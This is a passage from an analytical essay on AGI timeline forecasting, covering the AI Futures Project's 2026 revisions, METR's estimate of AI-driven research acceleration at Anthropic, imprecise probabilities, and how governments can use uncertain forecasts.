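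The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for April's change. METR had enlarged its task set, new models had kept up the fast trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

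Kokotajlo's first change, the shorter doubling time, mattered more. METR's longest 80% horizon at the time was 1.5 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate, reaching three years of work (6,000 hours) takes 66 months at the old doubling time and 48 at the new one. Lowering the threshold to one year saves another six months. The model's own dates are much earlier because it allows growth to accelerate. So about three-quarters of this shift came from the trend, which METR can keep measuring, and the rest came from a change of opinion about the threshold, which nobody can check yet.

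### Forecasting from a coding speed-up

By August the project wanted a method that depended less on the threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced two, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they preferred, on coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals.

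Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table shows how that date changes when one of the three estimates changes.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months to an Automated Coder |
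|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |

The threshold matters much less than it did for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's typical value, adds only four months. But the date is now very sensitive to the present uplift, and estimates of it ranged from 1.04 to 4. METR had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of developers, but thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April. If the uplift is 1.04, the extra speed is 0.04 and must double almost nine times to reach 19, which moves the forecast to 2030.

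The doubling time also relied on staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, this means the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the April answers reflected an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for researchers who thought growth was slower. If staff always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, the doubling time will still be right, but nobody knows whether that factor stays the same. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and warned that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

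The ranges around the August medians differed widely. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, had a median of January 2029 and a 90% date of January 2050. All three assumed companies would go as fast as technically possible. That condition wasn't clear in earlier forecasts, which may account for a little of the shift.

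The project also graded *AI 2027* again, and put actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The effect of AI on research speed lagged further behind than most other measures. The grade is an average over measures the graders chose, and a different choice can change it completely. For example, Naam calculated that the scenario's 80% time horizons were more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google had reported for real work inside the companies. That comparison is harsh, since the scenario's horizons refer to benchmark tasks.

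The group wrote in the post's summary that its timelines had become slightly shorter and its modelling and evidence had improved, "so we feel somewhat more confident".

### The test in November

A test came less than three months later. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

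The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

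Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) They calculated that this was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, research speed had been one of the measures furthest behind that schedule. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at less than 4%.

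Doubling the overall rate of progress requires making researchers much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computation. If computation is growing at the same rate as before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computation, so tripling it with labour alone requires nine times as much labour. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra estimates that AI must now be making researchers about ten times as fast, with a lot of uncertainty either way.

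Kokotajlo's August inputs imply a coding uplift of only about 2.5 by early November. Cotra's estimate is for all research labour, which AI should be speeding up less than coding. Most of the discrepancy must therefore be about how much AI was already helping in August, the input that most affects the simple method's result.

### New dates, from an old model and several simple ones

In November, the project switched its main forecast to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters who worked on the November update expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

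| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
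| Keeping only the old model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method is the closest to textbook belief revision. The forecasters used the old model to produce thousands of simulated futures and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecast date moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

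This procedure is sound if the model's structure is right, but the surprise is evidence that it isn't. Suppose someone had been 80% confident in the August model, which gave the new evidence a 4% chance, and 20% confident in a rival that gave it a 20% chance. After METR's estimate, the weights are 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the rival is now slightly more likely to be right than the August model. Filtering the August model's simulations ignores that change. It also makes the new date depend on the few extreme simulations that remain, which the forecasters had little reason to examine closely beforehand.

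Lifland and colleagues asked why the model had been wrong and considered changes to its parameters and structure, including how it treats coding by systems close to the Automated Coder level. They called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusion. They also published the probability they had given to the outcome that surprised them, which is unusual and admirable. But they moved to firm dates in 2027 before they knew which part of the model had failed.

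### How good was the evidence?

Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the central finding, so outsiders who accept the 80% figure are mostly trusting METR's judgement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic withheld the details about bottlenecks.

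METR's public data are consistent with a smaller acceleration. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to help from AI agents, which weren't good enough at the time. This explanation would fit the lower figure for all developers, and METR thinks that non-AI causes contributed in late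 2025. The redacted evidence may rule it out as the main cause of the current pace, but the public can't see that evidence.

Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* before changing his mind. His main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but not in the computation researchers use to test ideas. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster would want to give them more computation for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental computation speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without additional help from AI.

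Tadepalli also finds the reported uplift hard to believe. Anthropic's staff had put it at 12 in informal Slack polls, but by his calculation even an uplift of 7 would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computation, to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. That corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.2 was already some help and OpenAI may be getting less from AI than Anthropic is. Still, 1.24 × 1.11 is about 1.4, the same as METR's figure for all developers, so ordinary causes and modest help from AI could account for that figure, though not for a doubling at Anthropic.

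He adds that the evidence concerns the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI to arrive late often think superhuman AI researchers will still struggle to collect the data they need in other fields, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds.

Some people thought the forecasters should have been less surprised rather than more sceptical. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who made a large revision had misjudged the earlier evidence. Six weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, whereas Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

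Anthropic also knew more in August than it told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. So part of November's news was several months old, though outsiders couldn't have known it when the project published its August forecast. They could have allowed for a speedup close to two, since the public statement was consistent with both 1.1 and 1.97.

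### Surveys, crowds and panels

Other forecasts have also moved earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the ESPAI survey's median for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and Sarma and colleagues report that the median for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Although the second shift was much larger in years, the remaining wait shrank by about a third in both cases. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the surveys, so researchers had important new evidence.

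ESPAI can't show whether any individual revised too much, because the two surveys used different samples. It also doesn't ask respondents how much they expect to change their minds. The 13-year shift between the surveys is also smaller than the 17-year gap produced by changing the form of the question within the 2023 survey.

The crowd on Metaculus moved further. Its expected wait for the site's versions of AGI had fallen from about 50 years to about five as of 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. This doesn't necessarily mean the earlier forecast was worthless. Suppose that in 2020 the crowd had a median 50 years away and gave AGI an equal chance every year. It would have put the probability of AGI by 2030 at about 13%. A five-year median in 2025 raises that to 50%, and by the rule that limited Nadia, a rational forecaster could make that move up to 26% of the time. A 45-year change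 in the median is therefore quite possible for someone with a broad distribution, and would be damning only for someone who had nearly ruled out the early dates.

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a group of forecasters who look for signs of global catastrophe, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other changes from the same weeks, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's new expectation of superintelligence by 2030. Many of these people were reacting to METR's report, so their changes count as one piece of evidence rather than several, and all of them would have to be reversed if METR turns out to be wrong.

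The best data on individual revisions come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, in which 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, nine months apart. They rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

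Such small changes can be a mistake, even if they may look like good judgement. LEAP's panellists had expected slower progress than occurred on several benchmarks, which gave them some reason to revise their forecasts further. They answered for the second time in April and May 2026, before METR's report and before AI solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The panel's steadiness doesn't directly contradict the AI Futures Project's revisions, because an expected impact in 2040 can stay much the same while the expected date of AGI changes.

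### Learning, or too much confidence?

The project's revisions could reflect sound learning. Its forecasters moved their dates later when critics found mistakes, and earlier when METR measured faster progress. Their three consecutive shifts toward earlier dates in 2026 are weak evidence of bias, since three fair coin flips all match a quarter of the time. The November report also came from people with far better access to Anthropic than any outside forecaster had in August, and under the theory, strong evidence warrants a large revision.

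Lifland's August dates were compatible with the large revision he made in November. In August he gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, so his chance for the end of 2027 was probably about 20%. His chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by then would have been lower, perhaps 10%. In November it rose above 50%. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 50%. A rise that large within three months should be rarer, but it was still possible.

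The model did much worse, giving a probability under 4% to a fact about the present, or near enough, when plausible estimates of the coding speed-up ranged from 1.04 to 4. A range that wide should have made the forecasters very unsure how much AI was already accelerating research. Lifland widened the model's distribution by judgement to allow for unknown mistakes, and this worked better than the model's uncertainty estimate alone. The claim to be "somewhat more confident" in August looks premature.

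How strongly this counts against the model depends on whether METR is right. If overall progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3, the low end of what METR considered plausible, and AI accounted for 80% of the speedup, the AI-driven part would be about 1.2, in line with what Greenblatt expected before the report. In that case, the August model would look reasonable and the November revision would be a mistake.

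Tadepalli calls people's reactions to the report "suspiciously asymmetric". Under the theory, forecasters who moved their dates by a year or more because of a partly redacted estimate should be ready to move them back by a similar amount if, for example, Anthropic turns out to have greatly increased the computation it uses for experiments. If they already know they would explain such evidence away, their current dates are too early.

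## Should forecasters give precise probabilities at all?

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and had seen much the same data, yet their August median dates for an Automated Coder were more than two years apart. Most of the gap comes from inputs and adjustments that each chose by judgement. An outsider has no good way to tell whose choices are better, and may wonder why either forecaster settles on a single distribution.

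A forecaster with weak evidence can widen her distribution, as Ruth did when she spread her 80% interval over three decades. A wide distribution expresses uncertainty, but it is still precise. Ruth's gives AGI a 61% chance of arriving by the end of 2039, not 50% or 70%. She could instead say that the evidence supports several distributions and doesn't single one out, so her probability of AGI by then is anywhere between, say, 35% and 70%. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability.

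### Known and unknown odds

An old puzzle shows the difference. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is exactly one in three, but the chance of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two in three. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

No single probability distribution can justify both choices. Preferring red to blue makes sense only if red is more likely than blue. Preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" makes sense only if blue is more likely than red, since both options include yellow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that both choices can be reasonable for someone who dislikes betting on unknown odds. A set of distributions can represent that person's beliefs. The entry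 compares this set to a committee in which each member has one precise opinion and revises it in the usual way when new evidence arrives.

People may also choose this way because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn, so the puzzle doesn't prove that anyone should have imprecise beliefs.

### When nothing favours 40 over 50

Some evidence seems too thin to support an exact probability. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. It is hard to say whether the chance that the next object is toothpaste is 18%, 54% or 91%, and being cleverer wouldn't seem to help.

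Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would still have an exact probability, but he quotes several philosophers who disagree. When evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, James Joyce advises people to "refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all" and says their beliefs should include every distribution that the evidence doesn't exclude. John Maynard Keynes saw no scientific basis for calculating the probability of things like the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention. The probability that AGI, which nobody has invented yet, will arrive by a given date looks at least as hard to calculate.

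DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, asks whether people should sometimes decline to say that one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely. In an online exchange with Lifland about the *AI 2027* model, DiGiovanni applied this to timelines. If a modeller has reasons to set the median of some input at 40 and other reasons to set it at 50, with no clear way to weigh them, DiGiovanni would keep the whole range from 40 to 50. DiGiovanni was still willing to rule out some estimates. Given a choice between 2030 and 2060 as a median date for AGI, DiGiovanni would call 2060 unreasonable because AI was progressing too fast.

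Averaging the candidate distributions gives a single, wider distribution, but somebody has to choose the weights. If one distribution gives AGI a 20% chance within ten years and another gives 40%, equal weights produce 30%, while weights of 80% and 20% produce 24%. Davidson chose the weights for his own average by intuition. When nothing favours one set of weights over another, averaging just replaces an arbitrary choice of distribution with an arbitrary choice of weights.

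A simple test can reveal whether a forecaster has an exact probability in mind. She is offered a choice between a prize if AGI arrives by 2040 and the same prize if she wins on a wheel with a 50% chance of winning. If she considers the two equally likely, raising the wheel's chance to 52% should make her choose the wheel. If she still can't decide when the wheel's chance is 45% or 60%, then "50%" misdescribes her opinion, because being undecided is different from thinking the chances are equal.

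Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, so Clifton thinks the only real dispute is about how imprecise to be. DiGiovanni thinks the range should widen gradually as an event becomes less like those on which forecasters have had feedback. That is sensible, but DiGiovanni admits to having no exact rule for how wide the range should be. If nothing favours 40 over 50, there is probably little reason to stop at 50 instead of 53. The ends of a range are therefore arbitrary, although less usually depends on them than on an arbitrary median.

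Lifland agreed that nobody can pin down the model's inputs precisely. He thought such models were still valuable because they give people a framework to argue about and show how the forecaster reasons. DiGiovanni replied that if the beliefs behind a model are imprecise, publishing the range would show that reasoning better.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, wanted the authors to give the most prominence to the assumptions that largely determine the answer. One of these is the shape of the growth curve, which can halve the forecast time to a superhuman coder. Readers learn more from seeing a date for each shape than from seeing only the median of a mixture of shapes.

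### Turning down a certain five dollars

Elga objects that imprecise probabilities permit foolish choices. His example is about rain, but it works equally well with AGI. Someone offers Ruth two bets, one right after the other, and tells her about both in advance.

| | AGI by the end of 2036 | No AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

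If Ruth gives AGI a probability of p, bet A is worth 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p dollars on average, so she should accept it if p is below 60%. Bet B is worth 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10 dollars on average, so she should accept it if p is above 40%. Every exact probability is below 60% or above 40%, so someone who has one should always accept at least one of the bets.

Now suppose Ruth's probability is a range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of bet A then ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Each bet has a negative expected value over part of her range, so it seems reasonable for her to decline either one. But if she declines both, she gives up a certain $5.

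Elga considers several rules that would prevent this, and rejects them all.

- Ruth could bet as if her probability were the midpoint of her range, 45%. She would then have to value a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives at exactly $45, which is as arbitrary as an exact probability.
- She could narrow her range to fit what she has already done, so that declining bet A commits her to at least 60%. But declining a bet tells her nothing about AI, just as putting on a raincoat tells her nothing about the weather.
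- She could plan to accept bet B if she declines bet A. But once bet A has gone, bet B has the same consequences for her as for someone who never heard of bet A. If she cares only about money, Elga sees no reason why the earlier offer should matter.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga hasn't made his case.

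For practical purposes, making a plan seems a good enough answer. Ruth knows about both bets beforehand, so she can consider them as a pair and rule out declining both, since accepting both is better whatever the probability of AGI. A government department with a budget can keep to such a plan easily enough, even if Elga is right that a perfectly rational gambler who cared only about money would have no reason to stick to it.

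Elga's conclusion also gives published forecasts only limited support. He argues that a perfectly rational person has an exact probability, but he points out that two such people could have different ones on the same evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland could therefore both be perfectly rational despite their different forecasts, and anyone using those forecasts would still face a range.

### Does going to law school imply a date?

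Lifland makes a more practical argument for using numbers. In the AI Futures Project's reply to titotal, he argues that nobody can avoid decisions that depend on when AGI will arrive, so it is better to examine the assumptions behind them. His example is the decision whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a whole career. One person might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving during the degree and enroll because that is low enough. Another might ignore AGI as too speculative, which amounts to assuming that it is far away. A third might avoid any major commitment because the future is so uncertain, which amounts to assuming that AGI could well be close.

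Lifland was answering titotal's complaint that people were making life decisions based on a model backed by neither strong theory nor successful tests. titotal declined to offer a rival model, expecting that it would only add to the overconfidence, and recommended plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty". Lifland agreed, but pointed out that this advice gives little guidance without numbers. Extreme uncertainty could mean spreading the probability of AGI evenly over the next thousand years, which gives only a 0.5% chance in the next five. It could also mean giving some weight to company executives who expect AGI within five years, which would make the probability much higher.

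Lifland is right that refusing to give a number isn't neutral, but making a choice commits someone to much less than a full probability distribution. Suppose law school costs $200,000 in fees and lost pay and adds $800,000 to lifetime earnings, unless AGI arrives during the degree and makes it worthless. (For simplicity, AGI after graduation changes nothing.) If p is the chance that AGI arrives during the degree, enrolling is worthwhile when (1 − p) × $800,000 is more than $200,000, which means p is below 75%. A student who enrols only has to believe that p is below 75%, and doesn't have to decide whether it is 5% or 40%.

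Lifland also argues that combining a model with intuition is better than intuition alone. He and his co-authors compare their work to war games about Taiwan, which can't predict how a war would go but leave planners better prepared. That is true as long as people don't rely too heavily on a weak model. If its results seem precise and make people more confident than the inputs justify, they may make worse decisions than they would have without it.

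### One decision, three distributions

Some decisions depend on which forecaster's probability distribution is right. Suppose a ministry consults three forecasters before deciding whether to spend £10 million on preparations that help only if AGI arrives within five years.

The early forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in that time, close to Kokotajlo's view at the start of 2026. The middle forecaster gives it 20%, which is roughly what Ord gave transformative AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, with a median of 2038. The late forecaster, who is invented, gives it 5% and has a median around the middle of the century. (Kokotajlo and Ord were forecasting slightly different events, which the example ignores.)

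If p is the chance of AGI within five years and the preparations would prevent B million pounds of damage, their expected net benefit is p × B − 10 million pounds. They are worthwhile if p is above the break-even point, 10/B.

| Damage prevented if AGI comes in time | Break-even chance | Early (50%) | Middle (20%) | Late (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £400 million | 2.5% | +£190m | +£70m | +£10m |
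| £100 million | 10% | +£40m | +£10m | −£5m |
| £30 million | 33% | +£5m | −£4m | −£8.5m |
| £15 million | 67% | −£2.5m | −£7m | −£9.25m |

At £400 million the preparations are worthwhile under all three forecasts, and at £15 million under none of them. In both cases the ministry can decide without knowing which forecaster is right, so a range of 5–50% is as useful as an exact probability. Between those amounts, the decision depends on which forecast the ministry accepts. At £100 million the preparations are worthwhile under every forecast except the late one, and at £30 million only under the early one.

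In those cases the ministry can't decide from the range alone. If it weights the three forecasts equally, the average is 25%, which favours the preparations at £100 million but not at £30 million. The answer at £100 million is fairly secure. Even if the late forecaster gets 60% of the weight, the middle one 30% and the early one 10%, the average is 14%, still comfortably above break-even. The answer at £30 million changes more easily. Giving the early forecaster 60% of the weight and the others 20% each raises the average to 35%, which is enough to reverse it.

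A best guess can therefore be useful without being accurate to the nearest percentage point, if the ministry checks how wrong the guess would have to be to change the decision. The damage prevented is often as hard to estimate as the date. If officials can't tell whether that damage is £30 million or £100 million, a more precise timeline won't help them much.

### Probabilities as a basis for public policy

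Unlike a private individual, a government has to justify its decisions to the people they burden. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can justify a policy this way using current estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their paper is about existential risk, not AGI dates, and they don't object to such estimates in academic work or private decisions.

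They see only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but there are none for extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. For asteroids, the frequency of thousands of small impacts helps to predict that of large ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is to point to the forecaster's good record on other questions.

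Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't establish skill at estimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Even so, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would get a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

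This argument mostly doesn't apply to AGI dates, because probabilities like 5% and 50% aren't tiny. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance to each of twenty independent events whose real chance is 5%, about one will happen instead of ten, and the error will be obvious. Track records on nearer milestones can therefore expose large mistakes, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting some AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others. Their argument applies to the earliest dates in a forecast, where one forecaster may give AGI a 1% chance of arriving next year and another 0.01%.

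Narayanan and Kapoor's other objections apply more directly to AGI forecasts. They call the assumptions behind estimates based on the brain's computing power far more tenuous than those behind asteroid models. They also object to vague definitions of AGI, and to precise ones that make the target too easy. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought governments would learn little from an AI passing those exams, since the scores don't even show whether it can replace workers.

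How much justification a government needs depends on the policy. Weakly supported dates may justify hiring people who can test AI systems, because their work would probably be useful even if the dates were wrong. Such dates are a much weaker reason to ban companies from releasing models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

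One reader replied that governments should also make sure their policies help if the risk is high, and that so much uncertainty makes it hard to share Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The reader is right on both points. A government that ignores every unreliable probability will usually act as if the probability were zero, an estimate with no better support. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also argues that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy, though Hickman works for Metaculus, which publishes such probabilities.

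### Best guesses, scenarios and broad timelines

Acting on a best guess, as Lifland recommends, always gives an answer, which matters most to someone who can't split the decision, such as a student who has to accept or refuse a place. But the answer alone doesn't show how easily it would change.

In their report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues instead advise governments to use forecasts to pick out scenarios worth preparing for. (Language models wrote most of the first draft, which RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised.) They think governments should prepare for early AGI the way defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

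Some investments, such as technical staff and the ability to test AI systems, are useful whenever AGI arrives. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines. For example, a government that adopts strict near-term safety rules is assuming that AGI is close, and it should state that assumption and decide what evidence would make it reconsider. RAND proposes timing security measures by what AI has been able to do in tests. Help for displaced workers can wait until AI visibly affects jobs, but the systems that deliver it take years to build and must be ready before then.

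The ministry could apply this advice by preparing in stages. Suppose the full programme would prevent £100 million of damage, and the first stage alone would prevent £30 million of that at a cost of £2 million.

| Choice | Early (50%) | Middle (20%) | Late (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme, £10 million | +£40m | +£10m | −£5m |
| First stage only, £2 million | +£13m | +£4m | −£0.5m |

The first stage almost eliminates the expected loss under the late forecast, but it reduces the expected benefit under the early one by £27 million. The ministry can recover some of that benefit only if it gets enough warning to finish the programme.

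One of RAND's suggested signals for reassessment is AI completing software projects of several weeks without help. METR's longest time horizon in November was 27 hours. Reaching 80 hours, or two working weeks, would take about 1.6 doublings, which is less than six months at the latest pace. Real projects are messier than METR's tasks, so the signal may come later, but a government that needs two years to pass a law could still act too late. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many preparations won't be ready in time if the shortest timelines are right. They are also wary of signals that trigger a policy automatically, because AI has already passed several remarkable thresholds without governments changing much.

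Scenario planning still requires some judgement of probability. Planners have to decide whether a scenario such as AGI in 2029 is plausible enough to plan for, although a rough judgement will do. Governments can't prepare for everything. RAND warns that premature rules may favour large companies, which can afford to comply, and that nobody can count the research such rules prevent.

In Forethought's essay, Ord argues that because well-informed people disagree, each of them should hold a broad probability distribution over arrival dates. His 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. He wants governments and academics to prepare more for an early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI's dangers may neglect slower projects, such as founding a research field or training students. A decade of delay could also change the leading companies, governments and technologies,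 so he would put less effort into plans that fit only today's world.

Writing a book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving before then, so he calculates that the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Because this calculation uses a precise probability, his proposal deals with uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive but not with imprecision in the probability itself.

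Even so, the advice holds up well over a range. With the three forecasts from the ministry's example, the book keeps 50%, 80% or 95% of its value. If it would otherwise do more than twice as much good as the best quick alternative, all three forecasters should favour writing it. (Ord adds that work on AI safety may be worth more now, while few people do it, which raises the bar for slow projects.)

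A group can prepare for a range of AGI arrival dates more easily than one person can, because its members can each prepare for a different date. Someone who wants to influence AI policy within three years might join a state government now, while someone with thirty years might first build expertise. A compromise between the two could be a poor plan for either date, so an individual may have to rely on a best guess of when AGI will arrive.

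Different people need different things from a forecast, so forecasters should publish their best guess along with the other probability distributions their evidence allows. The AI Futures Project comes close by publishing each forecaster's dates separately. In August, the dates by which its forecasters saw a 90% chance of an Automated Coder were up to 40 years apart. These forecasters share a model, so they may well agree more than the evidence requires, and the range the evidence supports could be even wider.

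## What would justify confidence in a timeline distribution?

Forecasters can justify some confidence in an AGI forecast before AGI arrives by making dated predictions about nearer events, running their method on past data, comparing it with a simple rule, and publishing how much the forecast changes under different assumptions. These checks can expose a bad method early, though they don't test the AGI date itself.

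### Tests that don't need AGI

Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy. They cite an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. Repeated tournaments can therefore show which forecasters learn from feedback, as well as which were accurate in a single round.

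A milestone prediction tests an AGI forecast only if the forecaster explains beforehand how the two are connected. Ruth, the invented forecaster who gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, might say that she will raise it to 60% if AI can manage month-long projects by the end of 2027, and lower it to 45% if it can't. She must then give the milestone a one in three chance, because ⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 45% = 50%. If AI misses the milestone and she stays at 50%, anyone can see that she didn't update her forecast as she said she would.

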